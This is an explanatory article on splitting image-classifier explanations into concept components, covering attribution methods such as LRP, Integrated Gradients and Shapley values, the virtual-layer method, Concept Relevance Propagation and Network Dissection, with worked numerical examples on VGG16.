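# Splitting a model's explanation into concept components with labels, without labels, or by neuron

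## What a heatmap shows and what it leaves mixed together

Explainable AI is the field that tries to show why a trained model gave a particular output. Its most common tool for image classifiers is attribution, which divides the model's output score among the pixels of the input. The result is usually displayed as a heatmap, with red for pixels that pushed the score up and blue for pixels that pushed it down. A heatmap has only one number per pixel, but a pixel can affect the score for several reasons. Since 2017, researchers have developed methods that split the explanation into components, each tied to one concept, which is a property of the input that a person could recognise, such as a texture or an object part.

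In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) explained the score that VGG16 gave the class "basketball" on one photograph. VGG16 is an image classifier from 2014 that is still a standard test case in this literature. A standard attribution method produced a single heatmap. Their own method split it into four heatmaps, which add up to the original and separately highlight the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. Someone checking the model would probably accept the ball as evidence but might question the faces, because a model that counts faces as evidence for basketball could go wrong on a photograph of a crowd.

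The method returns four unnamed components. Chormai and colleagues chose the number four and gave the components names such as "court" and "ball" by looking at where the red appeared.

### From pixels to a class score

VGG16, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The network is a sequence of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the one before it. A neuron is the unit that computes one of those numbers, which is called its activation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This cut-off at zero is called ReLU, and every layer of VGG16 except the last uses it.

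Thirteen of VGG16's sixteen layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, here 3 × 3, over every position of its input grid and applies the same weights each time. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The early layers have 64 channels and the later ones 512. Chormai and colleagues split the basketball prediction at layer Conv4_3, which has 512 channels of 28 × 28 positions. The values of all 512 channels at one position form an activation vector, which lists what the layer computed about that patch of the image. Most methods for finding concepts work on collections of these vectors.

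The last layer outputs a class score, or logit, for each of the network's 1,000 classes. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*, interpret such an output as the amount of evidence for or against the class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The basketball heatmaps explain the logit. The logit is preferable because the probability of "basketball" also rises when a rival class's score falls, even if the basketball logit stays the same.

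### Four ways to divide the score

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the task as finding how much each input feature $x_1, \dots, x_N$ contributes to one output $f(x)$. The contribution of feature $x_i$ is called its relevance, $R_i$. The definition doesn't specify what counts as a fair division, and the main methods use different criteria.

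**Gradient times input** sets $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. The derivative measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Multiplying it by the pixel's value gives a first-order estimate of how much the score would drop if the pixel were set to zero (*Not Just a Black Box*, 2016). The estimate is exact for a linear model without a bias, but it can be badly wrong for a neural network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the method assigns $x$ an attribution of zero, even though $x$ is the only input.

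**Integrated Gradients** is their repair. Choose a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, move from it to the real input in a straight line, average the gradient along the way, and multiply by the distance each feature travelled:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a relevance of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the relevances add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness or conservation. The method needs between 20 and 300 calls to the network for one explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only suitable method of its kind under their axioms. Others later found counterexamples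 to the uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave four new sets of axioms under which the method is unique within a class of attribution methods.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a reward among cooperating players. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's score when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, among explanations that add up one effect per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the effects sum to the model's output, an absent feature has zero effect, and a feature's effect never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. Computing Shapley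 values exactly requires the model's output on all $2^N$ subsets of the $N$ features, so in practice people estimate them by sampling.

Two methods can both conserve the total and still divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and move from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, which raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the path, while Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right. Conservation is a useful check that the shares add up, but many different explanations of the same prediction can pass it.

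**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, is the method behind the basketball heatmaps. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score at the output neuron and pass it backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed to its sum. Write $a_j$ for the activation of a neuron in the lower layer and $w_{jk}$ for the weight that connects it to neuron $k$ above. The basic rule is then

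$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 2 to its sum. The inputs then receive relevances of 6 and 4. Samek and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. If the contributions were 3 and −1 instead, the inputs would receive 15 and −5. The total is still 10, but the individual values are larger, and they grow without limit as the sum of the contributions approaches zero. Practical versions of LRP therefore add a small stabilising term or give extra weight to positive contributions. Many versions also include the bias in the sum, so the bias absorbs some of the relevance and the total is only approximately conserved.

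The choice of variant matters because, as Ancona and colleagues proved, LRP with just the stabilising term gives the same result as gradient times input in a network with only ReLU nonlinearities. For VGG16, Chormai and colleagues used the variant that favours positive contributions. LRP is also fast, since it needs one forward and one backward pass. Samek and colleagues measured 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG16, against 5.8 for a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients. This speed helps when collecting relevance over thousands of images to look for concepts.

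### Why a pixel's score cannot tell colour from shape

A pixel affects the class score through many paths. Ancona and colleagues write the derivative of an output with respect to an input as a sum over all the paths that connect the two, where each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. The basic form of LRP sums over the same paths with slightly different factors. For a pixel on the edge of the basketball, some paths might run through channels that respond to orange and others through channels that respond to curved edges, but the sum merges their contributions into one number.

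Suppose the pixel has a relevance of 0.6. Colour could have contributed all of it, shape could have contributed all of it, or colour could have contributed 0.9 and shape −0.3. The heatmap would be identical in each case. A relevance of zero is just as ambiguous, because the pixel may have contributed nothing or may have made strong positive and negative contributions that cancelled out. Changing the attribution method doesn't help, since all four return one number per pixel.

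The basketball photograph is an easy case because the court and the ball lie in different places, so a careful viewer could guess at some of the four components from the single heatmap. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the heatmap gives the viewer no basis for telling them apart. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes where a network is looking from what it is seeing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists questions that people really want to ask, such as whether the "human" concept mattered, or which of "glass" and "paper" mattered more. Adding up the heat inside the outline of a glass doesn't answer such questions, because the total covers everything the model used in that area, including things that have little to do with glass.

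The meaning of "concept" varies in this literature. Poeta and colleagues quote a definition that admits any abstraction, "such as a colour, an object, or even an idea", and they also count clusters of similar samples, even when nobody has named them. Here the word has a narrower meaning, a property that a person could recognise. This includes properties of text, such as the grammatical number of a subject. What an unlabelled method finds counts as a concept only if someone looks at it and recognises it.

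A component is the part of an explanation that belongs to one concept. It has a total score, which for the ball would be how much it added to the "basketball" logit, and often its own heatmap, which shows the pixels that contributed to that amount through the concept. Both come from running attribution in two steps, first from the model's output score to concepts at an intermediate layer, then from each concept to the pixels. With LRP, and under mild assumptions about the model, the components' heatmaps add up pixel by pixel to the original heatmap, so the split adds detail to the standard explanation without contradicting it.

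### Where the concepts come from

Nothing in a layer of 512 channels announces which patterns of activation are concepts, so every method needs a source for them.

One way to split an explanation is by the network's existing neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored individual hidden units against labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, and gave a label to the units that matched.

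Concepts can also come from labelled examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a way for an analyst to specify a concept after the model is trained, using a set of example images. From these images, a simple classifier learns a direction in the model's activation space that matches the concept.

The remaining option is to discover concepts without concept labels. Ghorbani and colleagues began this approach in 2019 by cutting images of one class into segments and clustering the segments. By 2023, other methods factorised the activations, and Chormai and colleagues had searched for highly relevant directions.

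Labels can play a part in more than one of these approaches. Network Dissection uses them to name units already in the network, whereas methods that learn a concept direction from examples need labels to define the direction.

### Explaining a finished model or training a different one

All of these methods work on a trained model without changing its behaviour. Concepts can also be built into a model from the start. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the concept bottleneck model, in which one layer has exactly one neuron per concept (such as wing colour in a bird classifier) and the final prediction uses only that layer. Reading one neuron then shows how strongly the model detected a given wing colour.

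A bottleneck model needs training data with concept labels as well as the usual class labels. Some newer versions avoid this by taking a list of concepts from a knowledge base or a language model and scoring each image against the list with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space. A more basic limitation is that a bottleneck model is a new model trained to replace the existing one, so it doesn't explain why, for example, a hospital's current classifier flagged a scan.

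Disentangled representation learning is easy to confuse with this report's subject because of its name. It aims for a representation in which separate coordinates follow separate factors of variation in the data, such as an object's pose and the lighting. How a classifier uses those factors is a separate question. Lighting may vary widely across a set of photographs while barely affecting the score for "basketball", so it would deserve its own coordinate in the representation but almost no place in the explanation. Chormai and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, and "disentangled" in their title refers to the explanation, not the model.

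A method applied to a finished model can only use the representation that training produced. If a layer holds no separable trace of the ball's colour, no split of that layer's activations will yield a component for it.

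## Splitting a prediction over concepts and pixels

The procedure for splitting an explanation is the same whether the concepts come from neurons, labelled examples or a search without labels. Chormai and colleagues describe the network as a chain $x \mapsto h \mapsto y$. The image $x$ consists of pixels or small patches $x_1, \dots, x_P$, and $y$ is the class score. Between them lies $h = (h_1, \dots, h_K)$, where $h_k$ holds the network's internal values for concept $k$. Write $\mathcal{E}(s, t)$ for "divide the score $s$ among the parts of $t$", using any attribution method. The explanation then takes two steps:

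$$(R_k)_{k=1}^K = \mathcal{E}(y, h), \qquad (R_{pk})_{p=1}^P = \mathcal{E}(R_k, x)$$

$R_k$ is the total score of concept $k$, and $R_{pk}$ is the part of it that came through pixel $p$. The values of $R_{pk}$ for one concept form that concept's heatmap. If the attribution method conserves the score at both steps, all the heatmaps add up to $y$.

### The virtual layer

Few trained networks have a layer with a separate set of neurons for each concept. A typical layer is a list of activations $a = (a_1, \dots, a_D)$, and a concept may be spread over many of them. Chormai and colleagues therefore insert a virtual layer, which maps the activations to concept coordinates and straight back again. It uses an orthogonal matrix $U$ of size $D \times D$, whose columns all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Cut the columns into $K$ blocks, $U = (U_1 | \dots | U_K)$, and let the columns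 of block $U_k$ span the subspace for concept $k$. The virtual layer computes

$$h_k = U_k^\top a, \qquad a' = \sum_{k=1}^K U_k h_k = U U^\top a = a$$

The last equality holds because $UU^\top$ is the identity matrix for any orthogonal $U$. The rest of the network therefore receives its original activations, and its prediction stays the same on every image. In layer Conv4_3 of VGG16, $D$ is 512, and the same $U$ acts on the activation vector at each of the 28 × 28 positions. With four equal blocks, each concept has a 128-dimensional subspace.

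The idea came from work on signals. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) put a Fourier transform and its inverse in front of a time-series model so that the explanation could refer to frequencies, which people find easier to interpret than single time points. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) showed that, for the Fourier transform, computing Integrated Gradients directly in the frequency domain gives the same result.

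The three sources of concepts give different choices of $U$. If $U$ is the identity matrix, every component belongs to a neuron or a group of neurons. Chormai and colleagues search for the $U$ that maximises a measure of relevance. Directions learned from labelled examples usually aren't perpendicular, so they need a modified version of the layer.

### The context vector

To get $R_k$ with LRP, start at the class score and propagate relevance down to the reconstructed activations $a'$, which gives each neuron $j$ a relevance $R_j$. The virtual layer builds $a'_j$ as a sum of one contribution per concept, namely $(U_k)_j h_k$, where $(U_k)_j$ is row $j$ of the block $U_k$. The basic LRP rule divides $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions. Adding up what concept $k$ receives from all active neurons, and using $a'_j = a_j$, gives

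$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{(U_k)_j h_k}{a_j}\, R_j$$

The ratio $R_j / a_j$ is the same for every concept. Call it $c_j$, and set $c_j = 0$ for any neuron whose activation is zero. (Such a neuron must also have zero relevance, which the standard LRP rules guarantee.) Then

$$R_k = h_k^\top \sum_j (U_k)_j^\top c_j = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

Entry $c_j$ of the context vector $c$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ receives per unit of activation, so it measures how the model responds to that neuron on this image. The formula projects the activations and $c$ onto the concept's subspace and takes the dot product of the two projections. A strong activation gets a score of zero if the model doesn't respond to it, and a negative score if the model responds in the opposite direction.

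Other attribution methods give the same formula with a different $c$. For gradient times input, $c$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, it is that gradient averaged along the straight path from zero to $a$. *RelP* (2025), which applies LRP to language models, has an equivalent quantity called the propagation coefficient.

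Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, simplify the computation by changing how a few nonlinear layers behave during differentiation while leaving their outputs unchanged. The automatic gradient at any hidden layer, multiplied by the activations, then equals the LRP relevance. This modified gradient is the context vector, so a programmer can get it without dividing by activations that may be close to zero. On the language model Llama-3.2-1B, this method ran 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as a toolbox that computes the relevance explicitly at each layer. Arras and colleagues also suggest checking the code by setting all the biases to zero, in which case the relevances should add up exactly to the logit.

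### Why conservation cannot choose the concepts

The components always add up to the relevance that reached the layer. The proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_k R_k &= \sum_k a^\top U_k U_k^\top c \\
&= a^\top U U^\top c \\
&= a^\top c = \sum_j R_j
\end{aligned}$$

The proof assumes only that $U$ is orthogonal, so it holds for a random orthogonal matrix as well as for one that isolates the ball.

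Take a layer with two neurons, activations $a = (3, 1)$ and context vector $c = (2, -1)$. If each neuron is its own concept, the scores are $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $1 \times (-1) = -1$. Now use the two directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead:

$$R_1 = \frac{3+1}{\sqrt2} \cdot \frac{2-1}{\sqrt2} = 2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{3-1}{\sqrt2} \cdot \frac{2+1}{\sqrt2} = 3$$

Both splits total 5, but the neuron split contains one strong reason for the class and a weak one against it, while the rotated directions give two moderate reasons for it. Someone looking for evidence against the class would find it only in the neuron split. Rotating the pair of directions further can put the first component anywhere between about −1.04 and 6.04, with the two components still summing to 5.

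Negative components appear only when the activations and the response point in different directions, as they do here because of the second neuron. Chormai and colleagues prove that if $c$ is a non-negative multiple of $a$, every component in every orthogonal basis has a score of at least zero. The choice of axes inside a block never matters, since $R_k$ depends only on the subspace that the block spans. A method does have to group the right directions into each block.

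Attribution similarly depends on a choice. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) treats conservation as a constraint on how relevance flows, and obtains the different LRP rules from a separate choice of reference flow. Splitting relevance over concepts also requires choosing $U$.

### Sending each component down to the pixels

With LRP, the second step is an ordinary backward pass, except that it sets the relevance of every concept other than $k$ to zero at the virtual layer before continuing down to the image. Under the basic rule, neuron $i$ below the virtual layer receives relevance $a_i (U_k U_k^\top c)_i$ from concept $k$.

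In the two-neuron example, the component with score 2 sends 1.5 to the first neuron and 0.5 to the second. The component with score 3 sends 4.5 and −1.5. Together the neurons receive 6 and −1, which are the values they had before the split. Below this point the LRP step is linear in the relevance it passes down, because the activations and weights are fixed. Two filtered passes therefore add up to one unfiltered pass, and the components' heatmaps add up to the ordinary heatmap at every pixel:

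$$\sum_k R_{pk} = R_p$$

When the concepts are individual channels, the filter is a mask of ones and zeros. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) introduced this version for image classifiers. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) used the same mask in a network that takes genetic sequences as input, to find which bases contribute through one unit to the output for a given cell type.

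When a virtual layer is placed directly on the input, a component's total can be split over the neurons in more than one way, even after $U$ is fixed. The values 1.5 and 0.5 above weight each neuron by its own activation. Weighting each neuron by its own response instead gives $c_i (U_k U_k^\top a)_i$, or 4 and −2. These also total 2, and adding the other component still gives the neurons 6 and −1. If the two "neurons" are time points in a signal, both splits are reasonable ways to show when a frequency mattered. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) averages the two for Fourier components.

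### Why Integrated Gradients and Shapley values need an approximation

A filter works only for methods that pass relevance backwards. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have to treat $R_k$ as a new function of the image and explain it from scratch. This is difficult because $R_k$ depends on the image through both the activations and the context vector, which is itself the result of an attribution. Integrated Gradients would have to compute one integral inside another. Chormai and colleagues use 100 integration steps for the activations and 10 for the pixels, so an exact calculation would repeat the 100 steps at each of the 10 points and differentiate through all of them. Shapley values would require a sum over subsets of concepts inside a sum over subsets of patches.

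Their solution is to freeze the context vector at its value for the actual image, which turns $R_k$ into a simple weighted sum of activations:

$$\widehat{R}_k(x) = (U_k^\top a(x))^\top (U_k^\top c_{\text{fixed}})$$

Shapley values need an approximation in the first step too, because $U$ doesn't factor out of the Shapley formula. Chormai and colleagues compute a Shapley value for each whole channel and then divide it among the concepts with the LRP rule.

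Freezing $c$ preserves each component's total but changes how the total spreads over the pixels. A network with one concept shows this. Let the activation be $a = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$, the score $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$, and the input $(1, 2)$, so that $a = 2$ and $y = 1$. Ordinary Integrated Gradients moves from $(0, 0)$ to the input, and the score rises only in the last third of the path. The method assigns $\tfrac13$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac23$ to $x_2$. In the two-step version, the context value is 0.5, the average slope of $y$ as $a$ goes from 0 to 2. The frozen function is then $0.5a$, which assigns $\tfrac12$ to each input. Both explanations add up to 1, but the frozen version credits $x_1$ for raising $a$ early on the path, when the real score was still 0.

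For the same reason, the components' heatmaps from these two methods add up to the prediction, but not to the ordinary heatmap pixel by pixel. They add up to the prediction exactly only if the parts of the network below and above the virtual layer both output zero for an input of zero, which biases usually prevent.

| Method | Context value $c_j$ | Second step | Heatmaps add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
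| LRP | Relevance divided by activation | Filtered backward pass | The ordinary heatmap, at every pixel |
| Gradient times input | Gradient at $a$ | Chain rule through concept $k$ only | The ordinary heatmap, if the network is piecewise linear |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient from zero to $a$ | Integrated Gradients on $\widehat{R}_k$ | The prediction only |
| Shapley values | Channel's Shapley value divided by its summed activation | Shapley values of $\widehat{R}_k$ | The prediction only |

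### Choosing the method, the layer and the number of components

Chormai and colleagues chose their attribution methods with patch-flipping, which measures how fast the class score falls as image patches are removed in order of claimed relevance. They summarise each run by the area under the class-score curve, where lower is better. On one version of VGG16, random attribution scored 8.32, gradient times input 7.08, Integrated Gradients 6.18, LRP 5.78 and sampled Shapley values 4.91. On NFNet-F0, a more accurate classifier, LRP and Shapley values scored about the same, at 3.64 and 3.77.

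Chormai and colleagues also considered how easy the heatmaps were to read. A different LRP setting slightly improved the NFNet-F0 score, lowering it to 3.54, but it produced noisier heatmaps, so they kept the setting with the cleaner ones.

LRP has a clearer advantage in running time. An explanation with $K$ components needs $K$ heatmaps instead of one, so Chormai and colleagues put the running time at $K$ times that of an ordinary explanation, whatever the method. LRP is fast enough for this to be practical. Their Shapley setup divides the image into 14 × 14 patches and samples 25 orders of adding them, which takes about 4,900 evaluations per heatmap. This limited their benchmark of component methods to ten validation images per class with Shapley values. LRP is the sensible default unless the Shapley scores are needed for their own sake, especially as its component heatmaps also add up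 to the ordinary one.

The layer determines what kind of concept the split can find. When Chormai and colleagues reran Network Dissection on VGG16, they found channels that matched 10 distinct objects at Conv4_3 and 31 at Conv5_3, the last convolutional layer. The number of scenes rose from 1 to 11, while the number of textures rose only from 22 to 24. A late layer is therefore probably a better choice for a user who suspects that the model relies on whole objects or scenes. Their main experiments used Conv4_3 in VGG16, a stage of NFNet-F0 with 1,536 channels, and the last block of layers in ResNet18.

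The user chooses the number of components $K$. If $K$ is too small, unrelated concepts have to share a component, and if it is too large, one concept may split into several. With LRP, it is easier to fix a $K$ that is too large, because merging two blocks of $U$ gives a component whose score and heatmap are exactly the sums of the original two. Separating two concepts that share a component requires a new search.

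Chormai and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the layer and the number of components. They ran two versions of VGG16 on 50 ImageNet classes, first with four components at Conv3_3, Conv4_3 and Conv5_3, and then with 2, 4, 8 and 16 components at Conv4_3. At each setting, they compared their relevance-maximising search with an otherwise identical search that ignored the model's response by using the activation vector instead of the context vector. Relevance maximisation generally scored better at all three layers, and it scored better in most configurations when the number of components varied.

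The comparison used patch-flipping and two further measures. Separability is

$$\sum_p \max_k R_{pk} - \max_k \sum_p R_{pk}$$

averaged over images. Suppose an image has two pixels. If one component's map is $(4, 0)$ and the other's is $(0, 4)$, separability is $8 - 4 = 4$. If both maps are $(2, 2)$, it is $4 - 4 = 0$. Peakness takes the highest pixel value in each component's heatmap and adds these values up.

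These results support using the context vector in the search, and they make it unlikely that the advantage came from a lucky choice of layer or $K$. They don't show which layer or $K$ to pick, because each comparison was between two search methods at the same setting. Separability is also higher when components occupy different places. A perfect split of the basketball into colour and shape would put both components on the same pixels and score close to zero. Chormai and colleagues say that they focus on image networks whose concepts are spatially separate, and the measure is reasonable for those networks.

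### Comparing relevance across layers

The methods so far split the prediction at one layer. A user may also want to know whether a texture in an early layer matters because it feeds an object detector in a later one. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, define relevance in a way that can answer such questions. Their basic unit is a walk, which is a path through the network with one neuron from each layer. Each walk has a positive or negative relevance, and the relevances of all walks add up to 1.

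For a fixed output class, a concept's score is the total relevance of the walks through its neurons. A pixel's value in the concept's heatmap is the total relevance of the walks through both that pixel and the concept. These totals are like marginal and joint probabilities, except that they can be negative. Each walk passes through exactly one neuron in the concept layer, so adding over all the neurons there counts every walk through a pixel once, which explains the pixel-by-pixel sum.

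The new quantity is the joint relevance of neurons in different layers. To test it, Xiong and colleagues removed one group of neurons, then another, then both, and calculated how much of the effect depended on the two groups acting together. For pairs of VGG16 channels on 100 ImageNet images, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.53 with this measured interaction. The sum of the two channels' separate LRP scores had a correlation of about zero, though it is a weak baseline for an interaction. The gap was much smaller when they grouped neurons into clusters, with correlations of 0.40 for joint relevance and 0.33 for the summed scores.

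The fixed total of 1 is meant to make scores comparable between layers. Xiong and colleagues demonstrate this on a small recurrent network that reads 100 time steps, where only step 80 determines the label. Normalised relevance peaked at step 80, while the unnormalised version exploded towards the early steps. That growth was inevitable because the unnormalised version used an LRP rule that multiplies the total relevance by 1.5 at each layer. For rules that already conserve relevance, normalisation mostly rescales the scores.

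One drawback of joint relevance is that it no longer divides the prediction among neurons across the whole network. Requiring a walk to pass through a neuron in another layer usually leaves a smaller share of the prediction, just as adding an event reduces a joint probability. Xiong and colleagues sketch an alternative that does add up over all neurons, but leave a proper study of it to later work.

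The framework also takes the groups of neurons as given. In the two-neuron example, normalisation turns scores of 6 and −1 into 1.2 and −0.2, and scores of 2 and 3 into 0.4 and 0.6, but does not determine which split to use. The experiments used individual neurons, channels and clusters of positions, but not rotated directions like those in Chormai and colleagues' virtual layer.

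## Reading components off individual neurons

The simplest source of concepts is the network's existing neurons, which corresponds to using an identity matrix in the virtual layer. This requires no labelled images or search for new directions. In a convolutional layer, the natural unit is the whole channel, so layer Conv4_3 of VGG16 has 512 candidate concepts. The user still has to find out which ones mattered for a given prediction and what each one represents.

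### Following one channel down to the pixels

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues rank and map the channels with a method called Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). It extends LRP and has four steps:

1. Start LRP at the logit of the class to explain, with the relevance of every other class set to zero.
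2. Stop at the chosen layer. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions and rank the channels by their totals.
3. Pick a channel near the top, set the relevance of all the other channels in that layer to zero, and continue down to the pixels. The result is the channel's heatmap.
4. Add up the heatmap to get the channel's contribution to the logit, and divide by the total relevance to get its share.

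In step 3, the basic LRP rule gets one extra factor:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, m_j R_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 for the neurons of the chosen channel and 0 for the others in its layer. Below that layer, the ordinary rule applies. If some channels have negative relevance for the class, the shares of the others can add up to more than 100%. Achtibat and colleagues sometimes avoid this by dividing by the sum of the absolute relevances instead.

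A concept's total relevance can differ from the impression the ordinary heatmap gives. In one example, the eye stood out in the heatmap for "dog", although the fur contributed more to the prediction. The eye's relevance was concentrated in a few pixels, which made them bright, while the fur's relevance was spread thinly over the animal.

Achtibat and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered there, or how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. CRP ranked the channels of an intermediate layer, and they named the top ones by looking at example images. Channels 210 and 130 respond to dots, channel 10 to red spots, channel 187 to black eyes and channel 19 to stripes. The heatmaps of the two dot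 channels cover the torso, while those for the red spot and the black eyes lie on the head. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, which a viewer of the ordinary heatmap would probably not have guessed.

Achtibat and colleagues also cut the photograph into small regions and recorded which channels had the most relevance in each. The dot channels dominated most of the upper body. The red-spot channel came second in part of the tail, where the feathers have a thin red stripe.

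A user can apply masks in several layers at once. Keeping two channels in the same layer gives the sum of their heatmaps, while keeping one channel in each of two layers gives only the relevance that passed through both. A user can therefore break a late channel down into earlier ones for a single prediction. For example, when VGG16 classified a photograph as "bee eater", one late channel responded to animals on branches. Its relevance came partly from earlier channels for horizontal wood and partly from channels for colourful feathers.

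Merging the Northern Flicker's two dot channels into one "dots" component would be arithmetically exact with LRP, but it could mislead the user because channels that look alike can play opposite roles. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels in a version of VGG16 that all activated on buttons and keys. For the class "remote control", two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. A single "button" component would have let these contributions cancel, hiding how the network told the two classes apart.

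### Choosing example images by relevance

CRP returns a channel number, a score and a heatmap. To find out what the channel responds to, researchers usually look at the images that activate it most strongly, a practice called Activation Maximization. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization, which picks the images in which the channel contributes most to the prediction. For an image $x$, the two criteria are

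$$T^{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x), \qquad T^{\text{rel}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x)$$

where the sums run over all positions in the channel. The user can also take the highest single value in place of the sum. Achtibat and colleagues then crop each selected image to the region that the most active or relevant neuron can see, and black out the pixels with little relevance for the channel. After this step, the examples for channel 10 in the Northern Flicker case are all red, and those for channel 187 show only black or brown eyes.

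The two criteria can select different images because a strong activation sometimes has no effect on later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$. One image gives $a_1 = 10$ and $a_2 = 12$, so $y = 0$ and no relevance flows back through it. Another image gives $a_1 = 4$ and $a_2 = 1$, so $y = 3$. If $y$ has a relevance of 3, the LRP rule assigns 4 to $a_1$ and −1 to $a_2$. Activation Maximization would select the first image as the best example for $a_1$, whereas Relevance Maximization would select the second.

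This also happens in trained networks, such as VGG16, where one late channel activates on both cars and coarse patterns. The images that activate it most show brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. The images ranked highest by relevance are mostly grey, and the channel's top three classes by relevance are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". On the top alligator image, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. On the ambulance image that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%. Naming the channel from its most activating images would have missed its main use.

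The user can also restrict the search to one class. Another VGG16 channel was most relevant, on average, for "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The top images for the three classes showed red berries, red stripes and the red skin on hens' heads, which makes it easy to see that the common factor is the color red.

Achtibat and colleagues admit that it is hard to measure which set of examples explains a channel better, so they tested how much each set changed when they switched from the sum over positions to the highest value. The examples chosen by Relevance Maximization changed less. For one channel, three of the four ways of choosing examples returned sea scenes, while the fourth, highest activation, returned mostly the furry legs of dogs. Stability doesn't prove that the examples are right, and choosing by relevance can hide a pattern that activates the channel but rarely affects the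 output. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets, which seems sensible because a pattern that matters little on the usual data might matter on new data.

### Naming channels from labelled masks

Naming a channel by looking at example images takes time, and two people may choose different names. Network Dissection automates this by comparing each channel's activations with concepts that people have marked in images. Bau and colleagues collected these images from five existing datasets and called the collection Broden. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

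For each channel $u$, the method first finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. In other words, the threshold is the 99.5th percentile. The method then enlarges the channel's activation grid to the size of the labelled image and keeps the region above the threshold, $M_u(x)$. It compares this region with the mask $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$ by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together:

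$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU). A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the channel is named after the one with the highest IoU.

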